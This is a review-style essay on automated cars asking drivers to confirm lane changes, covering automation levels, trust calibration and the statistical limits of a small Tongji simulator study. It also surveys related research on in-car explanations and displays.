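# Driver confirmation of automated lane changes: effects on trust, decisions and driving performance

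## Who decides when an automated car changes lane

Some cars that can steer themselves on a motorway will propose a lane change, give a reason for it, and wait for the driver to agree. For example, a car doing 60 km/h comes up behind a queue moving at 20 km/h and slows to match it, while traffic in the next lane still flows at 60. A message appears on the dashboard: slow traffic ahead, change lane? If the driver presses a button, the car moves over and speeds up on its own. If the driver does nothing for six seconds, the message disappears and the car stays behind the queue. Muslim, Abe and colleagues (2024) used these speeds, the button and the six-second limit in *Changing Lanes with Conditional Driving Automation*, a driving-simulator study at the University of Tsukuba in Japan.

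Confirmation means that the driver must approve a manoeuvre the car has proposed before the car carries it out. If the driver does not respond, the car does not carry it out. An explanation is a message about what the car is about to do, why, or both. A takeover request is an alarm that sounds when the automation reaches its limits or a collision is close and the driver has to take the wheel. Muslim and colleagues call this alarm a "request to intervene". They call the calmer request for confirmation a "request to engage", and the car can keep driving after it.

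Drivers may trust a car more if it asks them to confirm lane changes, and they may stop a lane change that the car's software has misjudged. But a driver who has been paying only partial attention for twenty minutes may not be good at catching these mistakes.

### What happens inside a lane change

A lane change has roughly five steps: recognizing a reason to move, such as slow traffic or an upcoming exit; looking for a gap ahead and behind in the next lane; deciding whether to go; signalling; and steering. A human driver does all this in a few seconds and hardly notices the separate steps. Automation makes them visible, because an engineer can assign each one to the car or leave it with the driver.

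The formal definition of a lane change covers only the last part of this sequence. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rules for approving cars with this kind of driver assistance, the procedure starts when the indicator comes on and ends when it goes off. In between, the car moves towards the lane marking, crosses it and settles in the new lane. Finding a reason and a gap, and deciding to use it, all come before the procedure starts. Confirmation happens at the point of decision.

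Changing lane is a tactical decision, smaller and quicker than choosing a route but larger and slower than holding the wheel steady. UNECE classes the planning of manoeuvres under "tactical functions" and steering and speed control under "operational functions". The tactical level is a natural place to consult a human because lane changes come up only now and then, and staying in the lane is often acceptable. Nobody could approve every small steering correction.

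The driver still has limited time to decide. In the Tsukuba scene, the cars in the faster lane have a time headway of 10 seconds, meaning that one passes a fixed point on the road every 10 seconds. Once the automated car has slowed to 20 km/h, a faster car overtakes it every 15 seconds or so. A driver who takes the full six seconds to answer uses two fifths of that interval, and the gap that was alongside when the message appeared is by then 67 metres ahead of the automated car. Traffic in this scene is light. In denser traffic the gap may be gone altogether, so the car has to check the lane again after the driver agrees.

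Automated lane changes also differ in who starts them. In a driver-initiated lane change, the driver requests the manoeuvre, usually after seeing a reason for it. In a driver-confirmed lane change, the car proposes the manoeuvre and the driver approves it. In a system-initiated lane change, the car starts the manoeuvre without requesting approval.

### Who has to watch the road

What a driver's yes is worth depends on what the driver was doing a moment before. The usual vocabulary for this comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, which sorts driving automation into six levels in SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Three of them matter for confirmation:

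- Level 2, partial driving automation. The car steers and controls its speed, and the driver watches the road the whole time and remains responsible for the driving.
- Level 3, conditional driving automation. The car does all of the driving under set conditions. The driver may look away, at a book or a phone for instance, but has to take over within a short time when the car requests it.
- Level 4, high driving automation. The car does all of the driving under set conditions and does not depend on the driver to take over.

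These levels describe what the driver is supposed to do, which can differ greatly from what the driver actually does. SAE International gives the example of a person who stops monitoring the road while cruise control is on. That person is still the driver but is neglecting the role. The level depends on which function is running, so one car can operate at Level 2 on one stretch of road and at Level 3 on another.

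Pressing the same button therefore requires different things of the driver at each level of automation. At Level 2, the driver should already know what is in the next lane, so approving a change takes only a glance and a press. At Level 3, the driver may have to look up from a phone and work out the traffic from scratch in a few seconds. That driver lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. A driver can see a van in the mirror and still fail to notice that it is closing fast. A well-written message may not supply this awareness. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) pointed to a lack of direct evidence that information about the car's decisions and the traffic improved drivers' situation awareness during takeovers, or their performance with the car afterwards. At Level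 4, the driver's approval is more like a passenger telling a taxi driver which lane they would like.

A general answer is difficult because the experiments tested different levels of automation from the one now spreading on real roads. Muslim and colleagues simulated a Level 3 car. Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, also tested an approval step, in a simulated car at Level 4 or above. Advanced Level 2 systems are spreading faster than Level 3, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), partly because the manufacturer becomes liable from Level 3 upwards. Results from cars whose drivers may read a book do not necessarily apply to Level 2 cars, whose drivers must keep watching the road.

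### From suggestion to action

The SAE levels specify who supervises the driving, but not whether the car consults anyone before it acts. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people and computers might share control of underwater vehicles, provides an older scale that is more useful for this question. Its ten levels run from a human who does everything to a machine that ignores the human. Four groups of levels apply to lane changes.

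| Level | What the machine does | On the motorway | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one course of action | The display recommends the faster lane; the driver steers | The car stays in lane |
| 5 | Acts if the human approves | Confirmation | The car stays in lane |
| 6 | Acts unless the human objects in time | Veto | The car changes lane |
| 7 and above | Acts without asking | The car moves over by itself | The car changes lane |

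A veto means that the car carries out the manoeuvre unless the driver objects within a set time. Levels 5 and 6 can look almost identical from the driver's seat. Muslim and colleagues built both, each with a message, a six-second window and a button. Pressing the button approved the lane change at level 5 and cancelled it at level 6. If the driver had dozed off, the level 5 car would have stayed in the slow lane and the level 6 car would have changed lanes. They treat level 6 as the border between designs that give the human the final say and designs that give it to the automation.

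The research literature does not distinguish clearly enough between automation that needs the driver's approval and automation that acts unless the driver vetoes it. Du and colleagues introduce the scale by saying that the automation acts only with the user's approval at levels 4, 5 and 6, which is wrong for level 6. Their hypotheses also refer to a "restricted veto time", but the car described in their method needs the driver's permission. Anyone comparing studies of "driver approval" has to check what each car did when the driver did not respond.

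A single number on the scale also does not show which tasks the software does and which the human does. Later work by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, which Du and colleagues cite, assigned levels to separate functions, such as making a decision and carrying it out. In a car that requires confirmation, the level of automation differs between functions. The software finds the reason to change lane and the gap, and does all of the steering, while the driver takes part only in the decision.

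Sharing a decision between a person and a system is not necessarily better than leaving it to one of them. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an older laboratory study of a control task, found that people and a system generating options together did worse than either generating options alone. When the system selected the options, operators had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. This evidence is only indirectly relevant, since a driver who confirms a lane change is offered a single option and generates none. It is still a reason to test whether sharing the decision helps before assuming that it does.

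### Trust, and the right amount of it

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, gives the standard definition of trust in this field: "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. A driver on a motorway faces both uncertainty and vulnerability, because they cannot be sure what the car will do and could be hurt if it does the wrong thing.

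In Lee and See's account, trust is an attitude towards a machine and reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about the machine feed the attitude, which shapes an intention, which leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust and reliance do not always match. One driver may press yes after a long look in the mirror because she does not trust the car at all, while another who trusts it completely may let the request lapse because he is in no hurry. A count of accepted lane changes therefore measures reliance, and is weak evidence of trust on its own.

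More trust is also not always better. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. Both have caused problems outside cars. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left a faulty navigation system unmonitored for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, describes distrust in driving, where a driver keeps control even though the automation would have driven more safely and efficiently.

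If confirmation raises trust, the increase helps only drivers who trusted the car too little, and makes matters worse for those who already overestimate it.

A driver's trust can also be well calibrated for one function and poorly calibrated for another. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for trust that distinguishes between the parts of a system. For example, a driver might trust the car to keep its distance but doubt that it can judge gaps. Situational trust is trust in the car in one particular traffic situation, such as moving out from behind a slow lorry, rather than in general. A questionnaire at the end of a drive can easily hide these differences by averaging over them.

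### A good decision and a good manoeuvre

"Better driving" is similarly ambiguous, because it can refer to decision quality or driving performance. Decision quality is how often appropriate lane changes go ahead and inappropriate ones are stopped. Driving performance is how safely and smoothly the car carries out the manoeuvre, which researchers measure by gaps, steering, timing and crashes. A car can do well on one and badly on the other, for example by moving smoothly into a lane that ends in 200 metres.

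Driver confirmation can prevent bad lane changes, but it can also block good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a car proposes 100 lane changes, of which 90 are appropriate. Without confirmation, all 100 go ahead and the car is right 90 times. A driver who approves every proposal leaves that result unchanged and only adds delay. If the driver instead stops 8 of the 10 bad changes but also refuses 15 good ones, the car and driver together are right 83 times. Whether that is better depends on how serious each mistake is. Refusing a good lane change may mean a few minutes behind a lorry, while accepting a bad one may cause a collision, so the cautious driver is probably worth having.

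Muslim and colleagues measured driving performance by the time headway to vehicles in the next lane, the time the lane change took to begin, and the maximum steering wheel angle. These measures need careful interpretation because, when the car steers after the driver confirms, the steering angle mostly reflects the software, and the driver influences the results through the timing of the answer. If the driver ignores the message and takes the wheel, the same measures describe the driver.

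*Tactical-Level Explanation is Not Enough* (2022), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Tongji University, reports an experiment that measured trust, emotional experience and drivers' decision-making. Its mixed result for confirmation concerned the decisions, so it doesn't directly show any effect on steering or the gaps between cars. This experiment is behind the common framing of the issue as trust against driving performance.

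Several narrower questions remain. Does being asked make drivers trust the car more, or does the explanation that comes with the request have that effect? Does it matter whether the car treats silence as refusal or consent? When does a driver's answer prevent a mistake, and when does it block a sound lane change or allow a bad one? Is there any evidence that the manoeuvre itself becomes safer or smoother? How well does behaviour in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, predict what drivers do in a Level 2 car on a real motorway?

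## The experiment on explanation and confirmation

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether it helps drivers if the car explains an automated lane change, and whether adding an option to confirm it makes a further difference. Thirty drivers, ten in each of three groups, each completed four lane-changing scenarios in a driving simulator. The first group got only an indicator, the second got an explanation of the lane change, and the third got an explanation and could then confirm the lane change.

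The researchers used interviews and real-time question probes (questions asked during the simulation) to find out how the drivers reached their decisions. After the drive, the drivers filled in questionnaires on trust and emotional experience.

The *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction* received the paper in November 2021, published it online in August 2022 and printed it in April 2023, so later authors often date it to 2023. The full article is behind a paywall. The open abstract describes the results in words, without group means, effect sizes or test statistics. It also omits what happened in the four scenarios and how the researchers scored a decision.

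The abstract doesn't give the level of automation either. Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), in *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, a review of 135 papers, place the experiment among studies of SAE Levels 1 to 3, a range too wide to show whether the drivers were supposed to watch the road. They also class it among studies of explanations given before the car acts in critical situations, meaning situations that threaten health or life. If they are right, the scenarios may have been more dangerous than coming up behind a slow queue.

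### The three findings

Explanation alone had little effect on trust or emotional experience and made drivers' decisions worse, compared with giving drivers only an indicator.

The worse decisions are surprising because explanations are usually meant to help the driver. *Information vs situation* summarizes an earlier simulator study of messages that accompanied automatic braking. Drivers who heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better than drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking"). Both results could be right, since the braking study measured driving performance and Zhang and colleagues measured decisions.

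One possible cause is the time it takes to present and absorb extra information. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, discuss earlier work in which this delay lowered performance under time pressure. A driver who is reading a message is also not looking in the mirror. Another possible cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. A plausible reason on the display might make that check feel unnecessary. The abstract contains no evidence for choosing between these causes.

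It is also unclear whether the explanations gave drivers the reasons for lane changes. Zhang and colleagues introduce explanations as a way to communicate the reasons for a car's decisions. But Tekkesinoglu and colleagues cite the same experiment when they describe arrows, or a coloured "carpet" along the planned path, that show the car's direction without detailed reasoning. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues may be describing only part of the display. But if the explanation group saw little more than a path, the first finding has little to do with giving drivers reasons.

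The second finding is that the option to confirm a lane change after an explanation raised trust and had "two-sided effects" on decision-making performance. That phrase could mean at least three things. Drivers may have decided better in some scenarios and worse in others, stopped more bad lane changes but also blocked more good ones, or chosen more accurately but more slowly. The paper cites work on signal detection, a method that separates accepting bad lane changes from blocking good ones, but the researchers may not have used it. As it stands, the result is not evidence that confirmation either improves or worsens decisions.

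The abstract mentions no effect of confirmation on emotional experience. It also doesn't specify what the car did if the driver never answered. The phrase "option to confirm" suggests that the car stayed in its lane, which would make this confirmation in the strict sense, but it could also describe a car that changed lanes anyway after a pause.

The third finding is that situational trust and decision-making performance both varied significantly across the four scenarios. This means that some scenarios were harder, or felt less safe, than others. Showing that explanation helped in one scenario and hurt in another would take a separate test. The variation weakens the other two findings a little, because any average over four scenarios depends on which four the researchers picked. The same drivers might have produced different results with four easier lane changes.

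### What three groups can separate

The experiment varied two things, the explanation and the option to confirm. That makes four combinations, and Zhang and colleagues ran three of them.

| | No option to confirm | Option to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator only | 10 drivers | No group |
| Explanation | 10 drivers | 10 drivers |

The left-hand column shows how an explanation affects drivers who cannot confirm lane changes. The bottom row shows how the option to confirm affects drivers who already have an explanation. Comparing the top left cell with the bottom right gives the combined effect of the explanation and the option to confirm. No comparison shows the effect of the option to confirm without an explanation.

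In an invented example, average trust on a seven-point scale is 4.0 with an indicator, 4.1 with an explanation, and 5.0 with an explanation and confirmation. The experiment had no group of drivers who could confirm but got no explanation. If that group's average were 4.9, confirmation alone would account for nearly all of the increase in trust, and a carmaker could drop the explanation. If it were 4.0, confirmation would not raise trust without an explanation, and the carmaker would need both. The results for the three existing groups would be the same in both cases, so they cannot be used to tell which is true.

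A pure version of the missing group is probably impossible to create, because a car that asks "Change lane?" has already told the driver the planned maneuver, which is part of an explanation. But a group in which the car asks the question without giving a reason would still be useful. Du and colleagues did not test such a group, since the car in their study also paired its request for permission with an explanation.

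Readers cannot tell from the abstract which group trusted the car less than the drivers who could confirm lane changes. If it was the group that got only an explanation, the option to confirm made the difference. If it was only the group that got an indicator, the gain in trust came from the explanation and the option to confirm together.

Even the cleaner of these comparisons changes several things at once. A driver who can confirm a lane change has more control, gets a prompt to look up, and may have more time before the car changes lanes. Any of these might raise trust.

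The decision results are also hard to compare across groups. Drivers who could confirm a lane change could show their decision that way. Drivers in the other two groups had no such option, so they must have shown theirs in some other way, perhaps by answering a probe or taking the wheel. If so, the tasks differed slightly, because the first drivers decided whether the lane change happened, while the others judged one that would happen anyway. This could account for part of the difference in scores.

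### What ten drivers per group can show

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference that really exists. It depends on the size of the difference, the number of people, and how much people vary. Researchers usually aim for a power of 80% and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two groups of *n* drivers, the smallest difference that meets this standard is roughly

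(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the typical spread of drivers' scores around their group's average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With ten drivers per group the formula gives 1.25. The exact figure is about 1.32, because the researchers also have to estimate the spread itself from very few drivers.

That is a very large difference. If scores on a seven-point trust scale have a standard deviation of one point, confirmation would have to raise average trust by 1.3 points. A driver picked at random from the higher group would then trust the car more than a driver picked from the lower group about 82 times in 100. Smaller differences are easy to miss:

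| True difference, in standard deviations | Chance of detecting it with 10 drivers per group | Drivers per group needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7% | 394 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 26 |
| 1.32 | 80% | 10 |

These figures assume a standard t-test between two groups. Zhang and colleagues may have used a different test, but no ordinary test compensates for having only ten drivers per group. If they corrected for making three comparisons between groups, the detectable difference rises to about 1.6 standard deviations.

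The finding that explanation had "little effect" on trust is therefore weak. With ten drivers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a substantial increase or decrease in trust. Even if the drivers with an explanation and the drivers with an indicator had exactly the same average trust, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.94 to 0.94 standard deviations.

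A larger experiment at the same university did find an effect. In *Analysing the Effects of Scenario-Based Explanations on Automated Vehicle HMIs* (2023), 50 people used an automated valet parking system both with and without explanations, and the explanations improved their situational trust. Because each person tried both versions, a study of that size can detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations of the change in each person's score. Parking differs from lane changing, and people who try both versions can often guess which one the researchers favour. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat the weak trust result as proof that explanations have no effect.

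Small groups also exaggerate the effects that reach statistical significance. With ten drivers per group, a difference must be at least 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If confirmation truly raised trust by half a standard deviation, any significant estimate of that gain would be at least 1.9 times the true effect. So if the gain in trust was significant, its direction is more believable than its size, and a carmaker should expect a smaller gain than the one measured.

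The experiment also allowed nine tests, because it had three outcomes (trust, emotional experience and decisions) and three possible comparisons between groups. If nothing had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 37%. The real tests would not be independent, since they share the same drivers, and the researchers may have corrected for the number of tests. But one significant result among nine would be weak evidence on its own.

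Testing each driver in four scenarios helps somewhat. Each group produced up to 40 decisions, but these provide less information than decisions from 40 different drivers would, because someone who is cautious in one scenario tends to be cautious in the next. If scores from the same driver correlate at 0.3, averaging over four scenarios lowers the detectable difference to about 0.9 standard deviations of a single score. Even with 40 independent right-or-wrong decisions per group, there would be only an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that was right 80% of the time and one that was right 50% of the time.

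The scenario finding has the best statistical support of the three findings. All thirty drivers drove in all four scenarios, so a comparison between two scenarios can include every driver. It can detect an average change of about 0.53 standard deviations, measured against the spread of individual drivers' changes between the two scenarios.

Groups this small can also differ before the experiment starts. The abstract says the drivers were equally assigned to the groups but doesn't mention randomization. Even random assignment, with ten drivers per group, would leave about a one in four chance that two groups differ by more than half a standard deviation in any given trait, such as driving experience or general trust in technology. If one group happened to contain several trusting people, their trust could be mistaken for an effect of confirmation.

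### Later citations and the missing replication

Nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or published a direct critique of it. Tekkesinoglu and colleagues classify it without reporting its results. Molaei, Robert and Banovic (2025), in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, cite it to support the broader claim that naive use of existing explanation methods in automated vehicles "could even negatively impact decision-making". They mostly mean tools that help engineers debug AI models. Zhang and colleagues tested explanations for drivers in four lane-changing scenarios, so their experiment supports only a small part of that claim.

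Molaei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 83 people watched videos of real driving that they believed an automated car had recorded. A written explanation combined with answers to viewers' questions improved their understanding of the car's decisions, compared with watching alone. This is compatible with the worse decisions in the Tongji experiment, because the viewers weren't choosing whether a manoeuvre should go ahead, and people can understand a car's reasons and still approve a bad lane change.

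A useful replication would add the missing group and many more drivers. With 32 drivers in each of four groups, 128 in all, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of confirmation of half a standard deviation. It would need about 512 drivers to have the same chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the effect of confirmation with an explanation and its effect without one.

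## What an explanation contributes before the driver answers

In *Tactical-Level Explanation is Not Enough*, drivers made worse decisions when the car explained its lane changes than when it only signalled them. But an explanation can cover what the car will do, why, how certain its assessment is, and what it has detected around it, and these kinds of information bear on different parts of the decision.

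| Content | Example | How it can help | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the car will do | "Moving to the left lane" | The driver knows which mirror to check | It sounds like a settled plan |
| Why | "Slow traffic ahead" | The driver can judge whether the change is worth making | A good reason to leave one lane is no evidence of a gap in the next |
| How sure the car is | "90% sure" | The driver can check more carefully when the number is low | The number may be too high, or may be about the reason and not the gap |
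| What it has detected | A picture of the surrounding vehicles | The driver can compare it with the mirror and notice a missing vehicle | The driver may look at the picture and skip the mirror |

The reason for a lane change is the easiest part of the explanation for a driver to verify and possibly the least useful. A driver told "slow traffic ahead" can look up and confirm that there is a queue. However, the danger in a lane change is usually beside or behind the car, and the message gives no information about those areas.

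### What the car is doing, and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) reported the automatic-braking experiment mentioned earlier, which used a driving simulator at Stanford University. Sixty-four students drove a 12-kilometre course for about half an hour. They steered the car themselves, and it braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a jaywalker. About a second before the braking, one group heard a voice alert giving the action ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"), and a fourth heard nothing.

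Students who heard only the action crossed the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average, and those who heard both the action and the reason crossed it least, 1.06 times. Among students who didn't hear the action, hearing the reason ("Obstacle ahead") made no difference. Koo and colleagues found no significant effect on the other five measures (collisions, speeding, missed stop signs, traffic light violations and driving time), which is some reason for caution about this result.

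Drivers who heard a reason rated the car higher on an index of four adjectives (intelligent, helpful, dominant and reliable), with an average of 24.3 compared with 21.4 for drivers who heard none. Koo and colleagues treat this index as a sign of trust, although "dominant" is an odd fit. They also report that drivers felt best with the reason alone and most negative with the combined message. The published averages are hard to reconcile with that, because higher scores should mean better feelings, yet drivers scored 11.75 with the reason alone and 15.57 with the combined message. Koo and colleagues may have forgotten to reverse the scale when they reported the averages.

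Their explanation for the poor driving is that "Car is braking" makes the car seem in charge, so the driver becomes passive even about steering, which the car was not doing. Without a reason, the driver also has to work out what is going on. The combined message solves both problems, but it is a lot to take in within a second, which might explain the drivers' negative feelings.

The car braked without needing these drivers' approval, so the experiment provides little evidence about how messages affect drivers' choices.

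The result is also hard to apply to lane changes because a car that asks for confirmation can't really give the reason alone, which was the message drivers liked best. A driver who saw only "Slow traffic ahead" next to a button wouldn't know what the button does. The realistic choice is between "Change lane?" and "Slow traffic ahead. Change lane?", and the second resembles the combined message that led to the safest driving and the worst mood. "Change lane?" may still be less harmful than "Car is braking". If drivers became passive because the car seemed to be in charge, a question should have the opposite effect because it leaves the decision to them.

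### How much to show

In *Investigating drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles' decisions of lane changing events* (2020), Ayoub and Zhou asked 250 people in the United States to rate automated lane changes in an online survey, and kept 190 after removing those who answered suspiciously fast. They trained a model on recordings of real traffic to predict lane changes, and showed people some of the facts behind its predictions, such as the distance to the car ahead. Each person saw three, four, five, six or seven facts at a time. Twenty questions presented the facts as a table of numbers and twenty as a picture of the road.

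People found pictures less mentally demanding than tables. With five facts, for example, they rated mental demand at 3.42 out of 7 for the picture and 4.22 for the table, but the difference was not significant with seven facts. The number of facts had no significant effect on mental demand, although each person was tested with only one number of facts, so differences between people could have hidden an effect.

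More facts also made the lane changes seem riskier. In the picture format, perceived risk rose from 3.68 with three facts to 5.00 with seven. Trust in the picture displays followed no clear pattern. It was 4.74 with three facts, 3.97 with five and 4.72 with six. Ayoub and Zhou recommend pictures with four to six facts, the range participants tended to prefer, but the five-fact picture had the lowest trust of all ten displays. The preference is also probably a poor guide to design, since no participant had to decide whether a lane change should go ahead.

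One of their examples shows a more serious problem. The car is about to move left, and the four-fact display gives the distance to the car in front, the distance to the car ahead in the left lane, the current lane, and the speed of the car behind in the *right* lane. The distance to the car behind in the left lane, about 130 metres, appears only when a fifth fact is added, although it is the fact the driver most needs when deciding whether to approve the lane change. An explanation can accurately list the inputs a model relied on and still omit what the driver has to check.

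The kind of facts in an explanation matters as well as the number. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, 340 people watched six simulated drives, including one with an early lane change on a highway. Some saw no explanation. The others saw one of three types: what the car had detected ("Running pedestrian detected"), the detection and what it meant ("Pedestrian has an intention to cross the street"), or both of these and a prediction ("90% risk of hitting a pedestrian"). Trust was highest among people who saw the detection and its meaning, and significantly lower among those who also saw the prediction. However, following the most trusted explanation took more mental effort than watching with no explanation.

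All three kinds of explanation improved people's answers to the traffic questions that the researchers used to measure situation awareness. But the questions were multiple choice, and one of the correct answers in the training example was "Pedestrian's intention to cross the street", which is nearly the same wording as an explanation in the main test. People may have scored better partly because they had read the answer in the explanation, which they could do without looking at the road.

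### When the explanation is wrong

*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2025) tested false explanations paired with faultless driving. Its 232 participants watched short simulated drives, each in three versions. The car drove identically in all three, but its explanation differed. One version gave an accurate explanation: "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the wrong reason, naming a cyclist instead of the pedestrian. The third also gave the wrong action: "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road."

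| | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Every difference between adjacent columns was significant. The drop in confidence surprised Kaufman and colleagues because the driving had not changed, but it seems reasonable from the passenger's point of view. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist might make worse mistakes later, and the passenger cannot tell whether the car misidentified the pedestrian or only described them incorrectly.

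In a car that asks for confirmation, a wrong reason could lead the driver to refuse a good lane change. A wrong description of the action would be worse, because the driver would agree to one manoeuvre and get another. Participants seemed sensitive to this danger. When an explanation described the wrong action, they rated their satisfaction and their confidence in the driving each a little under half a point lower if the described action would have caused a crash.

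People would probably notice such errors less often in traffic than they did in the experiment. Each participant saw the same scene three times with different explanations, which makes the false ones stand out, whereas a driver who looks up from a phone gets the message only once. Kaufman and colleagues also cite work by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway.

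A carmaker could avoid these reactions by making explanations vague. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator, with lane changes among the events. On one ride, the spoken explanations used terms too general to be wrong, such as "vehicle" for every car, van and bicycle and "traffic sign" for every traffic light. On the other two rides, the explanations were specific. One in 22 contained an error on one of these rides, such as calling a car a van, and half were wrong on the other. The errors never affected the driving.

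Average anxiety was 2.81 out of 7 with vague explanations, 2.79 with specific and mostly correct ones, and 3.93 when half were wrong. Perceived safety was also nearly the same with vague explanations (4.89) as with specific, mostly correct ones (4.93). Passengers were therefore almost as comfortable with vague explanations, but these would be a bad choice for a car that asks the driver to approve lane changes, because they hide the evidence that the car has misread the road. The passengers Omeiza and colleagues studied had no control over the car, so they had less use for uncomfortable information than a driver who can refuse a manoeuvre.

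### What the car sees and how sure it is

A display of what the car has detected can reveal a mistake that an explanation in words would not. If the driver sees a motorcycle in the mirror but not on the display, they have a strong reason to reject the lane change. But they have to notice that the motorcycle is missing from the display, which is harder than noticing a warning.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether drivers can do this. They put 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that failed six times without an alarm, for instance by not detecting a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. A quarter of the drivers had no added display. The others had a display projected onto their view of the road, which showed coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, a green line for its planned path over the next three to five seconds,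 or both. During a failure, the box around the hazard was missing, the planned path ran into the hazard, or both.

Boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.61 points compared with no display, on a scale with a maximum of 7. The planned path produced no significant gain in awareness, but it raised trust by 15.5 points on a scale from 0 to 91. Drivers with both displays trusted the car most, 20.8 points more than drivers with neither, but rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw only the boxes. These estimates are rough, with 12 drivers per display. If the pattern holds for lane changes, showing the detected vehicles would do more to help drivers judge a proposed lane change than showing the planned path, which would mainly make them comfortable with it.

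Wang and colleagues left numerical confidence scores off their display to avoid overloading drivers. Omeiza and colleagues, however, describe earlier work in which an animated heartbeat showing the automation's uncertainty helped people match their trust to it. Taylor and colleagues mention another study in which information about uncertainty lowered trust, which may have been the right response.

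A confidence score helps a driver decide whether to approve a lane change only if it is lower for bad proposals than for good ones. If a car is right about nine proposals in ten and displays "90% sure" every time, the score is accurate on average but doesn't help the driver tell which proposals are wrong.

### Persuasion or distraction

An explanation could worsen a driver's decision by persuading the driver to approve lane changes more readily, whether good or bad, or by distracting the driver from the mirrors.

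An invented example shows how their effects differ. Suppose that without an explanation, a driver approves 85% of good lane changes and 20% of bad ones. Signal detection theory measures how well the driver tells them apart as

*d′* = *z*(good changes approved) − *z*(bad changes approved)

where *z* converts each percentage into a position on a bell curve. Here *d′* is 1.88. A persuaded driver has the same *d′* but leans further towards yes. A distracted driver leans no further towards yes but has a lower *d′*, say 1.0.

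| Driver | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Right decisions if 10% of proposals are bad | Right decisions if 50% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 20% | 85% | 83% |
| Persuaded | 95% | 41% | 91% | 77% |
| Distracted | 72% | 34% | 72% | 69% |

Persuaded and distracted drivers both approve more bad lane changes, but the persuaded driver also approves more good ones, while the distracted driver approves fewer. Researchers therefore have to count approvals of good changes as well as bad ones to tell the two explanations apart. Persuasion also increases the total number of right decisions when bad proposals are rare, and in this example it lowers that total only when roughly a third or more of the proposals are bad. If the four scenarios in the Tongji experiment were mostly sensible lane changes, and the researchers scored decisions by whether they were right,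 persuasion is unlikely to explain the worse decisions.

There is fairly good evidence that explanations can change how people feel about a manoeuvre without telling them more about the traffic. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, showed 270 people online videos of a car following another vehicle, changing lane or braking hard. Each person saw one situation three times: with only a status message, with a neutral explanation, and with the same explanation plus soothing, sympathetic wording. Compared with the status message, the neutral explanation lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale and the soothing one by 0.34. The two explanations did not differ significantly in perceived risk, but the soothing one improved people's mood by 0.18 points more than the neutral one.

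The effect of wording did not differ significantly between lane changing and the other situations. Jin and colleagues found that a kind phrase can make people feel better about a lane change, but they did not ask anyone to approve a manoeuvre, so their study does not show whether such a phrase would make people accept a bad lane change.

Wang and colleagues' trust results bear more directly on the danger of trusting a faulty system, because their car really was failing. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car more, even though in the failures that path could lead straight into the hazard. There is no sign that this trust made them slower to act. Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures, and the type of display by itself had no significant effect on success. But Wang and colleagues calculated that they had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display,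 so some harm could have gone unnoticed.

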